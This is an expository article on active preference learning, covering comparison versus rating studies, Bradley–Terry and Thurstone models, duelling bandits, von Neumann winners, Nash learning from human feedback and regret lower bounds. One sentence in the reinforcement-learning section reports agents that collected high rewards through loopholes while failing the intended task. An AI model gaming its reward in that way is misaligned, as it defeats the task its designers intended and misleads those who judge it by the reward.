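# Duelling Bandits and Preference Elicitation: The Origins of Active Preference Learning for Reinforcement Learning

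## What is learned from a comparison?

Active preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses things for a person to compare and uses the answers to estimate what the person wants. Each question, usually "which of these two do you prefer?", is called a query. Every answer takes someone's time, so choosing queries well saves money and patience.

Researchers in three fields studied how to choose which comparisons to request before the problem became a topic in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with behaviour over many steps. Duelling bandit algorithms look for a good option without showing people too many poor ones. Preference elicitation methods, which came from decision theory, calculate how much an answer would improve a decision. Bayesian optimisation from comparisons searches large design spaces when a person can judge designs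 only against each other. All three depend on what can be learned from a single comparison.

### Comparing and scoring

Most people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to put a number on either. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) measured the difference with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, giving each task to 100 workers. Some workers typed in numbers, such as the distance between two cities. Others saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger. Shah and colleagues then converted the typed numbers into comparisons to mark both groups the same way. The typed distances were in the wrong order 46% of the time, compared with 17% for direct comparisons. For the areas of circles, the figures were 18% and 6%. Comparing was faster and less error-prone in all seven tasks, though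 for advertising taglines the error rates were close, at 31% for typed numbers and 29% for comparisons. Because taglines have no right answer, "error" in that task meant disagreement among workers.

The experiments suggest that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. If they did, scores would be more informative than comparisons, because sorting a list of scores recovers every comparison.

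Experts show the same pattern. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings by both comparison and rating. Agreement among the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, which could by itself have made the rankings more stable, but the advantage remained in a control with equal numbers of judgements.

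A comparison yields at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can yield several. But Shah and colleagues proved that, when pairs are sampled evenly, the error of the best possible estimate shrinks at the same rate under either method as the number of answers grows. The better method depends on how noisy each answer is, and they advise measuring this noise on a few items with known values before choosing.

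### From answers to utilities

To learn from comparisons, a learner needs a rule connecting what people choose with how much they value it. The psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) proposed one. It started from the fact that a person shown the same two handwriting samples twice may give different answers. Thurstone supposed that each sample produces a momentary impression, which fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person reports whichever impression is stronger at that moment. He spaced his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, and acknowledged that the scale was "at best an artificial construct". In Case V, the simplest version, all impressions fluctuate equally and independently, and the distance between two items is 1.41 times the normal deviate of the observed proportion. If 80% of judgements favour one sample, the deviate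 is 0.84 and the samples lie 1.19 units apart.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the rule that most later work uses in 1952. They gave each option $i$ a positive worth $\pi_i$ and set the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to its share of their combined worth. Writing $u_i = \ln \pi_i$ for the utility of the option turns this into the logistic formula:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

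A link function turns a difference in utility into a probability of winning. Thurstone's model uses the normal curve and Bradley and Terry's uses the logistic curve, but the two give very similar fits on real data. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) credit the Bradley–Terry formula to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players, and collect many separate arguments that lead to it. One of the simplest is that odds should multiply: if A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A should be a 6-to-1 favourite over C. Only the Bradley–Terry model has this property for every set of three options.

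In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) worked through a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. The fitting procedure adjusts the worths until each version's predicted wins match its actual wins.

| Version | Comparisons entered | Won | Fitted worth | Utility, measured from version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 66 | 0.108 | 0 |
| 2 | 261 | 205 | 0.519 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 117 | 56 | 0.229 | 0.75 |
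| 4 | 115 | 45 | 0.143 | 0.28 |

The formula predicts that tasters would prefer version 2 to version 1 83% of the time, which is 0.519 / (0.519 + 0.108). They actually preferred it in 112 of 140 direct comparisons, or 80%. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4 directly, but both were compared with versions 1 and 2, so the model can predict that version 3 would win 62% of the time. Such indirect predictions reduce the number of comparisons needed. They are also the most likely to be wrong if people's answers do not follow the formula, though here a statistical test gave Bradley no reason to doubt the fit.

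### What comparisons leave out

Adding 100 to every utility in the table raises version 2 to 101.57 and version 1 to 100, but the difference is still 1.57 and the predicted 83% is unchanged. The same holds for every pair, because $(u_i + c) - (u_j + c) = u_i - u_j$ for any constant $c$, so no number of further tastings could tell the two sets of utilities apart. Comparisons reveal only the differences between utilities, not their level. The tasters established that version 2 was the best of the four, but not whether it was worth selling.

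The size of a utility difference does matter. Doubling all the utilities would raise the predicted chance that version 2 is preferred to version 1 from 83% to 96%, which the data would contradict. The inconsistency of the answers sets the unit of utility, so that a difference of one means the better option wins 73% of the time.

When no chain of comparisons connects two groups of options, each group has its own unknown level of utility. If the tasters had compared version 1 only with version 2, and version 3 only with version 4, the utilities of the first pair could both rise or fall by the same amount relative to the second pair without changing the predictions for either comparison. A set of queries therefore has to link all the options to put them on one scale. To recover the level, the learner needs information other than comparisons. Zhao and colleagues took the order of the paintings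 from comparisons and used the ratings on which experts agreed closely to place that order on a scale from 1 to 5.

Comparisons reveal little about how far apart two options are if one wins almost every time, since the answers would look alike whether the other was somewhat worse or vastly worse. Judgements of single options have a similar weakness when they all come out the same way. *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (2026) gives an example of each weakness, for a learner that can ask about one option or compare two, with logistic responses in both cases. When all the options score very high and lie close together, comparisons are far more informative, because nearly all single judgements are favourable. Single judgements are more informative when the best option is far ahead of the rest, because their outcomes are then less predictable than those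 of comparisons.

### Learners that choose

The standard model of learning by choosing is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A player faces several machines, or arms, each paying out at random around an average that the player does not know. Each round, the player pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. The player must choose between pulling the arm with the best record so far (exploitation) and trying another that might be better (exploration), which risks a lower payout. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the problem to William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where the arms are treatments and a doctor must choose one for the next patient.

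In a duelling bandit, the player picks two arms and learns only which of them won. A preference matrix, unknown to the player, holds the probability that each arm beats each other arm. The gap is the distance of such a probability from one half, and small gaps take many duels to detect. The Bradley–Terry model is one way to fill in the matrix. With ten arms there are 45 pairs, each with its own probability, but the model can compute them all from nine utility differences.

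Some learners track their uncertainty explicitly with Bayesian updating. They begin with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate set of utilities before any answers arrive. After each answer, they multiply each candidate's probability by the probability of that answer if that candidate were correct, then rescale the results to sum to one.

Suppose a café sells four coffees, with utilities measured relative to coffee A, so A's utility is 0. The owner knows that C's utility is −4. B is a new blend whose utility is equally likely to be +1 or −3, and D's utility is equally likely to be −1 or −7. The owner offers a customer a choice between A and B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the customer picks B 73% of the time if its utility is +1 and 5% of the time if its utility is −3. If the customer picks B, the probability that B is better than A rises from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.05),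 or 94%. If the customer picks A, that probability falls to 22%.

Reinforcement learning extends the bandit to sequences of decisions. At each step an agent, such as a program steering a robot, is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. Usually a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Writing that function is hard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that collected high rewards through loopholes while failing at the intended task.

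Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written reward function with comparisons. A person chooses between two trajectories, and from many such choices an algorithm can fit a reward model, a function that predicts how highly people value a trajectory. For language models, the trajectory is usually a whole response to a user's prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the Bradley–Terry formula as a widely used basis for fitting reward models. Models fitted this way can't determine the absolute level of the rewards, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response leaves the fit unchanged.

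### Three goals for a query

The café owner has one more comparison to request. Which pair to serve depends on what the answer is for.

Suppose only one customer remains, and the owner cares only about what that customer drinks. The best offer is then two cups of A. The owner learns nothing from the comparison, but replacing one cup with B, whose value is −1 on average, would make the serving worse. If more customers are coming, offering A with B can be the better choice. It lowers the serving's value by 0.5 on average, counting a serving as the mean of its two cups. But the owner can switch to B if it wins, which raises the expected value for each later customer by about 0.29, so two later customers are enough to justify the trial. The goal in this case is to show good options while learning. Failure is usually measured by regret, the total shortfall compared with always showing the best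 option.

Suppose instead that the owner is choosing next year's house coffee and does not mind what the taster drinks today. Only B could displace A, so the owner should serve A and B. Finally, the owner might want to know how much people like all four coffees, perhaps to set prices. D's utility is the most uncertain, and C is the best coffee to compare it with because C's utility lies midway between D's two possible values.

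| Pair served | Average utility served | Chance of naming the best coffee afterwards | Expected remaining uncertainty (sum of variances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 50% | 13.0 |
| A and B | −0.5 | 84% | 11.0 |
| C and D | −4 | 50% | 5.6 |

The conflict between serving well and identifying the best option also appears in ordinary bandits. A learner that keeps its regret low pulls inferior arms increasingly rarely, but according to *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017), identifying the best arm quickly requires giving every arm a fixed share of the pulls throughout. *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification* (2018) describes methods that are optimal for regret as exploring too slowly to identify the best arm, and methods that are optimal for identification as exploring too aggressively to keep regret low. Duels can soften this conflict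 because, as Wang and Ding (2026) point out in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, a learner can keep its current favourite in one position and test challengers in the other. How much this helps depends on whether one good option is enough for the pair to serve well.

Finding the best option can also take fewer queries than estimating every utility, as an example from reinforcement learning shows. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that gathers food for a person whose tastes it does not know. The robot can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. It has time for only a few moves, and only two routes could be the best. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so those two ratings cannot affect the choice. The robot can find the best route with two queries, about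 the apple and the corn, while learning every reward takes four.

A learner should sometimes ask about options other than the leading candidates. *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (Soare, Lazaric and Munos, 2014) studies arms that share underlying features, so that pulling one arm gives information about the others. An arm that is certainly not the best can still be the right one to pull if its result helps to separate the two leading arms.

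### A short chronology

Thompson began bandit theory in 1933, and Herbert Robbins developed it in 1952, followed by Tze Leung Lai and Robbins in 1985. Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims introduced duelling bandits in 2009. In preference elicitation, Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr published a method in 2000 for choosing questions by their value to a decision, and Craig Boutilier extended it to sequences of questions in 2002. Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani published a Bayesian model of comparisons in 2005, and Eric Brochu, Nando de Freitas and Abhijeet Ghosh used it in 2007 to choose the comparisons as well.

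Kaufmann and colleagues date preference-based reinforcement learning to 2011, when Riad Akrour's and Weiwei Cheng's groups introduced it independently. Akrour's and Aaron Wilson's groups added active selection of queries in 2012. Paul Christiano and colleagues combined preference learning with deep neural networks in 2017, and Long Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the language model InstructGPT in 2022.

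## Which option is best when preferences can run in a circle?

The duelling bandit problem came out of web search. Clicks are a poor way to score a page of results because people tend to click whatever is near the top, relevant or not. In 2008 Filip Radlinski and colleagues showed how to use clicks to compare two rankings instead. They interleaved the rankings into a single list and checked which one had supplied the results people clicked. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, treated each interleaved list as a noisy duel between two ranking methods. They wanted a sequence of duels that would lead a search engine to a good method without showing people clearly bad results along the way.

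Their arms formed a continuous space. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, set out the version with a fixed list of $K$ arms, such as the handful of ranking methods that come with a search product. When arms $i$ and $j$ duel, arm $i$ wins with probability $p_{ij}$, their entry in the preference matrix, which does not change over time or depend on earlier duels. One of the two arms always wins, so $p_{ji} = 1 - p_{ij}$, and an arm that duels itself wins half the time. The gap is

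$$\Delta_{ij} = p_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and arm $i$ *beats* arm $j$ if the gap is positive. Beating an arm therefore means winning more often than not, however narrowly. In the search example, a gap of 0.01 means that 51% of users prefer one ranking to the other.

In an ordinary bandit, the best arm is the one with the highest average payout. A preference matrix contains no payouts, and whether it identifies a best arm depends on how orderly the preferences are.

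### How much order to assume

Yue and Joachims made the strongest assumption, that utilities and a link function determine every win probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If arms A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 in that model, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% and A beats C 88%.

Yue and colleagues did without utilities and kept two regularities that the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's Case V both produce. Suppose $i$ ranks above $j$, and $j$ above $k$. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the gap between $i$ and $k$ to be at least as large as each of the two smaller steps. The stochastic triangle inequality requires it to be no larger than their sum:

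$$\max(\Delta_{ij}, \Delta_{jk}) \;\le\; \Delta_{ik} \;\le\; \Delta_{ij} + \Delta_{jk}$$

In the example, 0.38 lies between 0.23 and 0.46. Such regularities reduce the number of duels needed, because an arm that loses heavily to any arm ranked above it must lose at least as heavily to the best arm. The learner can therefore discard it without comparing the two.

A total order is a weaker assumption than strong stochastic transitivity. It requires only that the arms can be listed so that each beats all those below it, by any margin. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.51, and B beats C with probability 0.99. The order A, B, C holds, but strong stochastic transitivity fails, because it would require A to beat C with probability at least 0.99.

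Real preferences can be almost as uneven as those in the example. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes a relaxed form of the condition that multiplies $\Delta_{ik}$ by a factor $\gamma$ before comparing it with the smaller steps. Strong stochastic transitivity corresponds to $\gamma = 1$, and the example needs $\gamma = 49$. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) reported values of 4.85 for 16 search rankers, 11.6 for 32 and 47.3 for 64.

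A still weaker assumption is that there is a Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm. The other arms may then beat one another in a circle. But often there is no Condorcet winner. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) drew random subsets from 136 search rankers and simulated the clicks of users looking for general information on a topic. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the subsets grew. The remaining option is to assume nothing about the matrix and define "best" in a way that still works.

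### Four definitions of the winner

A group's preferences can be disorderly even when each person's are consistent. The uneven example above could come from 100 people, of whom 50 rank the arms A-B-C, 49 rank them B-C-A, and one ranks them A-C-B. If each duel asks one of these people at random, A beats each of the other arms 51% of the time, even though 49 people rank A last and 99 rank B first or second.

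A slightly different mixture of rankings produces a circle. Suppose four of ten people rank the arms A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Seven people prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A. Every arm loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner.

| Winner | Definition | Uneven example | Circular example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Beats every other arm | A | None |
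| Borda | Has the highest average chance of winning against the other arms | B, with 0.74 (A has 0.51, C has 0.25) | A, with 0.55 (B has 0.50, C has 0.45) |
| Copeland | Beats the largest number of other arms | A | Three-way tie |
| Von Neumann | A lottery over arms that wins at least half the time on average against any arm | A every time | A 40%, B 20%, C 40% |

If the Bradley–Terry model holds and one arm has the highest utility, that arm wins under all four definitions. The choice of definition matters only when preferences depart from such a model.

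The lottery in the last row wins exactly half its duels against an opponent that always plays A. It draws A 40% of the time and wins half of those duels, draws B 20% of the time and wins 30% of them, and draws C 40% of the time and wins 60% of them, for a total of 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.50. It also wins half its duels against B and against C. In a circle of three, each arm's share of the lottery is proportional to how far the win rate between the other two is from 50%, so B gets the smallest share because A and C are the most closely matched.

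### Why the lottery always exists

Dudík and colleagues named the von Neumann winner after John von Neumann, whose minimax theorem guarantees that every preference matrix has one. The proof treats the matrix as a game between two players, Ann and Ben. Ann chooses a lottery $w$ over the arms, Ben chooses a lottery $u$, and each draws an arm for the duel. Ann's payoff is her chance of winning minus one half, and Ben's is the negative of hers.

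Suppose Ann has to announce her lottery first, and Ben then picks the reply that is worst for her. The most she can guarantee herself is

$$v = \max_{w} \min_{u} \sum_{i,j} w_i \, \Delta_{ij} \, u_j$$

If Ben announces first instead, Ann can tailor her reply to his choice. The minimax theorem implies that this gives her no advantage as long as both may use lotteries, so her payoff is still $v$. But the game is symmetric and Ben has the same arms as Ann, so when he announces first he can guarantee himself $v$, which leaves her with $-v$. Her payoff is therefore both $v$ and $-v$, so $v = 0$. This means that some lottery gives Ann at least an even chance against every reply, including every single arm, and that lottery is a von Neumann winner.

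The argument depends on lotteries. In the circular example, a player who announces a single arm loses to whichever arm beats it. A lottery between two arms that don't tie also loses, because the stronger of the two beats it.

Economists and voting theorists had found the same object earlier. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) traces it to work by Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984, who studied it under the name "maximal lottery". Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can compute it quickly once the preference matrix is known.

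The Borda and Copeland definitions also always produce at least one winner, so the lottery has no advantage in that respect. Dudík and colleagues objected that both change when someone adds identical copies of an arm. With a copy of C added to the circular example, B beats two arms while A still beats one, so B becomes the sole Copeland winner. B's Borda score rises to 0.57 and A's falls to 0.50, so B becomes the Borda winner too, although seven people in ten prefer A to B. The von Neumann winner changes only in that C's 40% is divided between the two copies. Copies matter in machine learning because a large set of candidate policies may contain many that behave identically.

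They also constructed a five-arm matrix in which one arm is both the Copeland and the Borda winner, yet the lottery never picks it. That arm beats three of the others and loses to the fourth 75% of the time. Such conflicts were rare in their search data, where the lottery included at least one Copeland winner in over 99.9% of the matrices sampled. Among more than a million matrices, no lottery needed more than five arms, and the vast majority needed one or three.

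### Condorcet or Borda?

Most early algorithms looked for a Condorcet winner, and Zoghi and colleagues gave two reasons for this. The first is that a search company wants to satisfy its users, and more of them would choose the Condorcet winner over the Borda winner than the reverse, so how the two fare against other arms is irrelevant. The second is that finding the Borda winner needs no special algorithm. To pull arm $i$, an ordinary bandit algorithm can duel it with a random opponent and count a win as a reward of one and a loss as zero. The arm's average reward is its Borda score, so the arm with the highest average reward is the Borda winner.

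Estimating Borda scores from duels with random opponents works, but it can waste duels. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe work by Kevin Jamieson and colleagues on preference matrices with a few strong arms and many weak ones that always lose to them. If two strong arms do equally well against 99 opponents and differ by 0.2 in their chance of beating the hundredth, their Borda scores differ by only 0.002. The number of duels needed to tell the arms apart grows with the inverse square of the difference, so it takes about 10,000 times as many duels with random opponents as with the one informative opponent. Jamieson's group designed an algorithm that exploits this structure.

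The argument from users' choices is convincing when a Condorcet winner exists and people will choose between the two finalists. It is weaker when the winning margin is tiny and the other options matter. In the uneven example, choosing A gives 49 people in 100 their last choice, while choosing B gives only one person theirs. B is also the better product to launch against a varied field of rivals, since it wins 74% of duels against a random opponent and A wins 51%. But B's advantage depends entirely on C being in the comparison, so if nobody would ever be offered C, only A's narrow majority over B matters.

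Borda is also a practical target when the learner can't assume any order in the preferences. Hilgendorf (2018) used it in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, where preferences can change arbitrarily from round to round. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) still treats Condorcet and Borda as separate objectives.

### The lottery as a training goal

A lottery is awkward for a company that has to choose one search engine, but it suits a language model, which already draws its response to a prompt at random from many possible ones. Each possible response is an arm, and the model's policy is a lottery over these arms.

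Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, made this lottery the goal of training. They replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. They then looked for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a response from $\pi$ wins against one from $\pi'$. When both players use this policy, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. For a single prompt with a finite set of responses, it is the von Neumann winner.

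One of their examples has three responses and three groups of people. Each group firmly prefers one response to another and is indifferent about the other two pairs, and together these preferences form a circle. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the Nash policy gives the responses probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%. A policy that maximises a fitted reward always gives the same response, and a small change in group sizes makes it switch entirely to another.

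Munos and colleagues also argued that a reward model depends too much on which responses happen to be in its training data. When every pair appears equally often, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their total wins, which is the Borda order. In the circular example, it would rank A first, but adding a copy of C would move B to the top. A preference model with enough data would estimate the same probability of A beating B with or without the copy.

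In their algorithm, Nash-MD, the language model writes one response and an opponent, a blend of the current and initial models, writes another. The model's reward is the estimated probability that its response wins. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, so training aims at a modified equilibrium rather than exactly at the von Neumann winner. For policies simple enough to store as a table, they proved that the distance to this equilibrium falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

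In a test on summarising text, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge, the best Nash-MD version beat a model trained with an ordinary reward 59.8% of the time. Versions whose opponent stayed much closer to the initial model lost to the reward-trained model. Munos and colleagues warned against treating this as a fair comparison, because they had not tuned the settings thoroughly and the two approaches used different learned models.

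Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that one learner can play both sides of the game. Two identical learners starting with the same policy would face the same situation and so make the same updates. In practice, the learner produces several trajectories, and each earns a reward equal to the share of the others it beats.

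Swamy and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences. With three options and three groups whose combined preferences were circular, their method found the right lottery almost exactly, while training with a reward model usually settled on a single option. Another test used circular preferences over the direction in which a simulated four-legged robot ended up, and that direction went around in full circles over the course of training. The proof covers the average of all the policies during training, so the final policy may still be cycling. Reward models did better in some tests with noisy simulated answers, because fitting a model averages out the noise.

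Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if they contain no circle. They then assumed that at least three labellers each rank all of a language model's responses at random, with better responses tending to come higher. Under this assumption, as the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one circle approaches one and the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero. With three labellers, the probability of a Condorcet winner roughly halves each time the number of responses quadruples. When there is no Condorcet winner, the Nash policy mixes at least three responses.

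These results depend on small panels. In this random model, the chance that a labeller ranks one response above another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so majority votes in a large enough population would form no circle among responses of different worth. Many of the circles appear because the panel stays small while the number of responses grows, so a lottery that preserves them would partly preserve noise. The case for the Nash policy is stronger where groups of people disagree consistently, as in Munos's example.

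Other recent work extends the game or replaces it. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, trained each policy against a population of opponents and reported better results than two-player methods on instruction-following benchmarks. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the two-player game to image generators. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps circular preferences in a weighted graph without solving for an equilibrium. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) notes that the Nash methods rely on a fixed preference model and describes alternatives in which the players move in turn. In one, a second model sees the first model's response and tries to write a better one.

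Experiments with language models do not yet show that the gains come from handling circular preferences. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) aims at the same equilibrium, and Tsai, Nanda and colleagues independently rebuilt its practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). On a benchmark that adjusts for response length, training raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. GPT-4o also rated the training responses, supplied examples of good ones and judged the final comparisons, which may have inflated the gains. The practical version lacks the theory's guarantees. It also gives each response a single score and builds training pairs from the score differences, so its training preferences for any one prompt can't run in a circle.

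## How is regret measured, and how low can it go?

A duel puts two arms in front of a person, so any measure of regret has to combine the shortfalls of both. Suppose arm 1 is the Condorcet winner. The shortfall of arm $i$ is then its gap to the winner, $\Delta_{1i}$, which is zero for arm 1 itself. Busa-Fekete and colleagues list three ways to combine the shortfalls when arms $i$ and $j$ duel:

$$r_{\text{average}} = \frac{\Delta_{1i} + \Delta_{1j}}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{strong}} = \max(\Delta_{1i}, \Delta_{1j}), \qquad r_{\text{weak}} = \min(\Delta_{1i}, \Delta_{1j})$$

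If arm 1 beats arms 2 and 3 with probability 0.6, the possible duels cost:

| Duel | Average regret | Strong regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 against itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm 1 against arm 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Arm 2 against arm 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The appropriate measure depends on what people do with the two options. A search engine that interleaves two rankings dilutes the better one, so average or strong regret fits. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, give food delivery apps as an example where weak regret fits, because a customer who sees two restaurants is satisfied if either is the favourite.

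Papers use these names inconsistently. Saad, Carpentier and colleagues (2024), in *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits*, use "strong" for the average. This hardly affects the theory, because the maximum of the two shortfalls is never more than twice their average. Chen and Frazier's binary version matters more, because each duel adds a full unit of strong regret unless both arms are the winner, and a full unit of weak regret unless at least one is. Detecting a gap of $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ duels, so the total is of order $1/\Delta$ if each duel adds about $\Delta$, but of order $1/\Delta^2$ if each adds 1. The regret below is weighted by gaps unless described as binary.

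### The free duel carries no information

In an ordinary bandit, pulling the best arm adds no regret and still gives the learner a sample of that arm's reward. In a duelling bandit with average or strong regret, the only duel that adds no regret is the best arm against itself, and the learner learns nothing from it, as when the café owner serves two cups of coffee A.

To keep regret low, a learner must eventually spend nearly all its rounds on this uninformative duel, which cannot show whether the learner has settled on the wrong arm. All its evidence must come from duels that add regret, so the lowest possible regret depends on how much evidence the learner needs and how little regret each piece of evidence can add.

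### How much evidence an inferior arm requires

Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015) derived both quantities in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*. Their bound covers *consistent* algorithms, whose expected regret over $T$ rounds grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ on every preference matrix with a Condorcet winner. This condition excludes algorithms that do well only by luck. For example, an algorithm that always duelled arm 1 with itself would have no regret if arm 1 were best, but would incur a fixed amount of regret every round if it were not.

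The proof compares the true matrix with an altered one, in which an inferior arm $i$ has a slightly better than even chance against each arm that beats or ties with it in the true matrix. This makes $i$ the Condorcet winner, so a consistent algorithm must duel it with itself in almost every round under the altered matrix, but hardly ever under the true one. The algorithm can tell the two matrices apart only from duels between $i$ and the arms whose entries changed, because every other duel has the same probabilities in both.

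The evidence from one such duel has a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p$ is the probability that $i$ wins, it is

$$d(p, \tfrac12) = p \ln(2p) + (1-p)\ln\bigl(2(1-p)\bigr)$$

This is the average evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale, that one result gives for the true probability $p$ over an even chance. It is zero when $p$ is one half and close to $2\Delta^2$ when the gap $\Delta$ is small.

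Now suppose the algorithm stops collecting evidence against $i$ slightly too early, at $(1-\varepsilon)\ln T$. Any course of events that has probability $P$ under the true matrix then has probability of at least roughly $P/T^{\,1-\varepsilon}$ under the altered one. Consider the event that the algorithm stops early and rarely duels $i$ with itself. Under the altered matrix, this would mean paying regret in nearly all $T$ rounds, and a consistent algorithm can do that only with probability close to $1/T$. So $P$ can be at most about $T^{-\varepsilon}$, which shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The algorithm must therefore collect at least about $\ln T$ of evidence. With $N_{ij}$ for the number of duels between $i$ and $j$, the requirement is

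$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j \text{ beats } i} d(p_{ij}, \tfrac12)\, N_{ij}\Bigr] \;\ge\; (1 - o(1)) \ln T$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that vanishes as $T$ grows.

Each duel between $i$ and $j$ adds $(\Delta_{1i} + \Delta_{1j})/2$ to the average regret, and it counts as evidence only against whichever of the two tends to lose. The learner therefore cannot do better than to eliminate each inferior arm through the opponent that offers the most evidence per unit of regret:

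$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[R(T)]}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \sum_{i \neq 1} \; \min_{j \text{ beats } i} \; \frac{\Delta_{1i} + \Delta_{1j}}{2\, d(p_{ij}, \tfrac12)}$$

The sum has $K-1$ terms, so for fixed gaps the regret is of order $K \log T$. Yue and colleagues had already established that order. The new result was the exact constant, which an algorithm called RMED attains as $T$ grows.

When the winner is the opponent that rules out arm $i$ with the least total regret, and its gap over arm $i$ is small, the term for that arm is about $1/(4\Delta_{1i})$, so halving the gap doubles the arm's contribution to the regret.

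The bound is no lower when the learner knows that the arms have a total order. Moving arm $i$ to the top keeps the other arms in order, so the learner must still allow for the altered matrix. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) proves a bound that also grows with $\log T$ when there may be no Condorcet winner. The learner then needs enough evidence that no arm loses to fewer others than its chosen arm does. *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) extends the argument to a learner that can also observe numerical rewards. This learner should explore each inferior arm using whichever kind of feedback adds less regret.

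### When the best opponent is not the winner

One of the matrices in the paper by Komiyama and colleagues has four arms. Arm 1 beats each of the others with probability 0.6. Among the others, arm 2 beats arm 3, arm 3 beats arm 4 and arm 4 beats arm 2, each with probability 0.9. To eliminate arm 2, the learner can duel it with arm 1 or arm 4.

| Opponent of arm 2 | Chance that arm 2 loses | Evidence per duel | Duels needed | Regret per duel | Total regret |
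|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.6 | 0.020 | 49.7 ln T | 0.05 | 2.48 ln T |
| Arm 4 | 0.9 | 0.368 | 2.7 ln T | 0.10 | 0.27 ln T |

For arm 2, a duel with arm 4 adds twice as much regret as a duel with the winner, because both arms are inferior, but it gives 18 times as much evidence. The same ratios hold for arms 3 and 4 when they duel their strongest opponents. Over a million rounds, eliminating all three arms adds about 103 to the regret if each duels the winner, and about 11 if each duels its strongest opponent, counting only the terms that grow with $\ln T$.

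A learner should therefore judge a query by the evidence it gives per unit of regret. Including the likely winner lowers a duel's regret but can also make the result less informative. When two arms lose to the winner by the same small gap, and one beats the other by more than about 1.4 times that gap, a duel between them gives more evidence against the losing arm per unit of regret than a duel between that arm and the winner. Strong stochastic transitivity rules this case out.

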